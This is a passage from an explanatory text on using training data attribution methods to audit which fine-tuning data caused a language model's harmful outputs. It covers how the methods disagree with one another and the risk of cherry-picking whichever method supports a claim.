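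Those small models also tracked the large one less reliably on single questions than on whole-test averages. Agreement was strong for most individual questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but weaker in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The auditor should therefore compare the models' average loss over many harmful answers. The large model in that study had only 760 million parameters, so the results may not hold for a commercial assistant.

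### When attribution methods disagree

The easiest check is to apply several attribution methods to the same model and see whether they agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning) and shared words.

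Methods from different families generally ranked the training data very differently. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Even within a family, the rankings agreed only moderately.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is lenient because it fits the prediction separately for each output and would count a reversed ranking as perfectly predictable. This kind of agreement isn't enough for an auditor, who needs to know which batch came first.

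Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. If a company had 20 equally innocent batches and tried 12 methods whose rankings were independent, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one method ranked batch 17 first. The rankings of real methods aren't independent, so the figure would differ, but this is another reason for the auditor to fix the method in advance.

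Agreement between two gradient-based methods is weak evidence that their scores are right, because both may favour the same examples that merely resemble the output or have large gradients. Disagreement between a gradient-based method and one based on text similarity doesn't show which ranking is wrong, since the two measure different things. If a gradient-based method ranks batch 17 highest and an embedding-based method ranks batch 9 highest, the auditor should ask for fine-tuning runs without batch 17, without batch 9, and without both.
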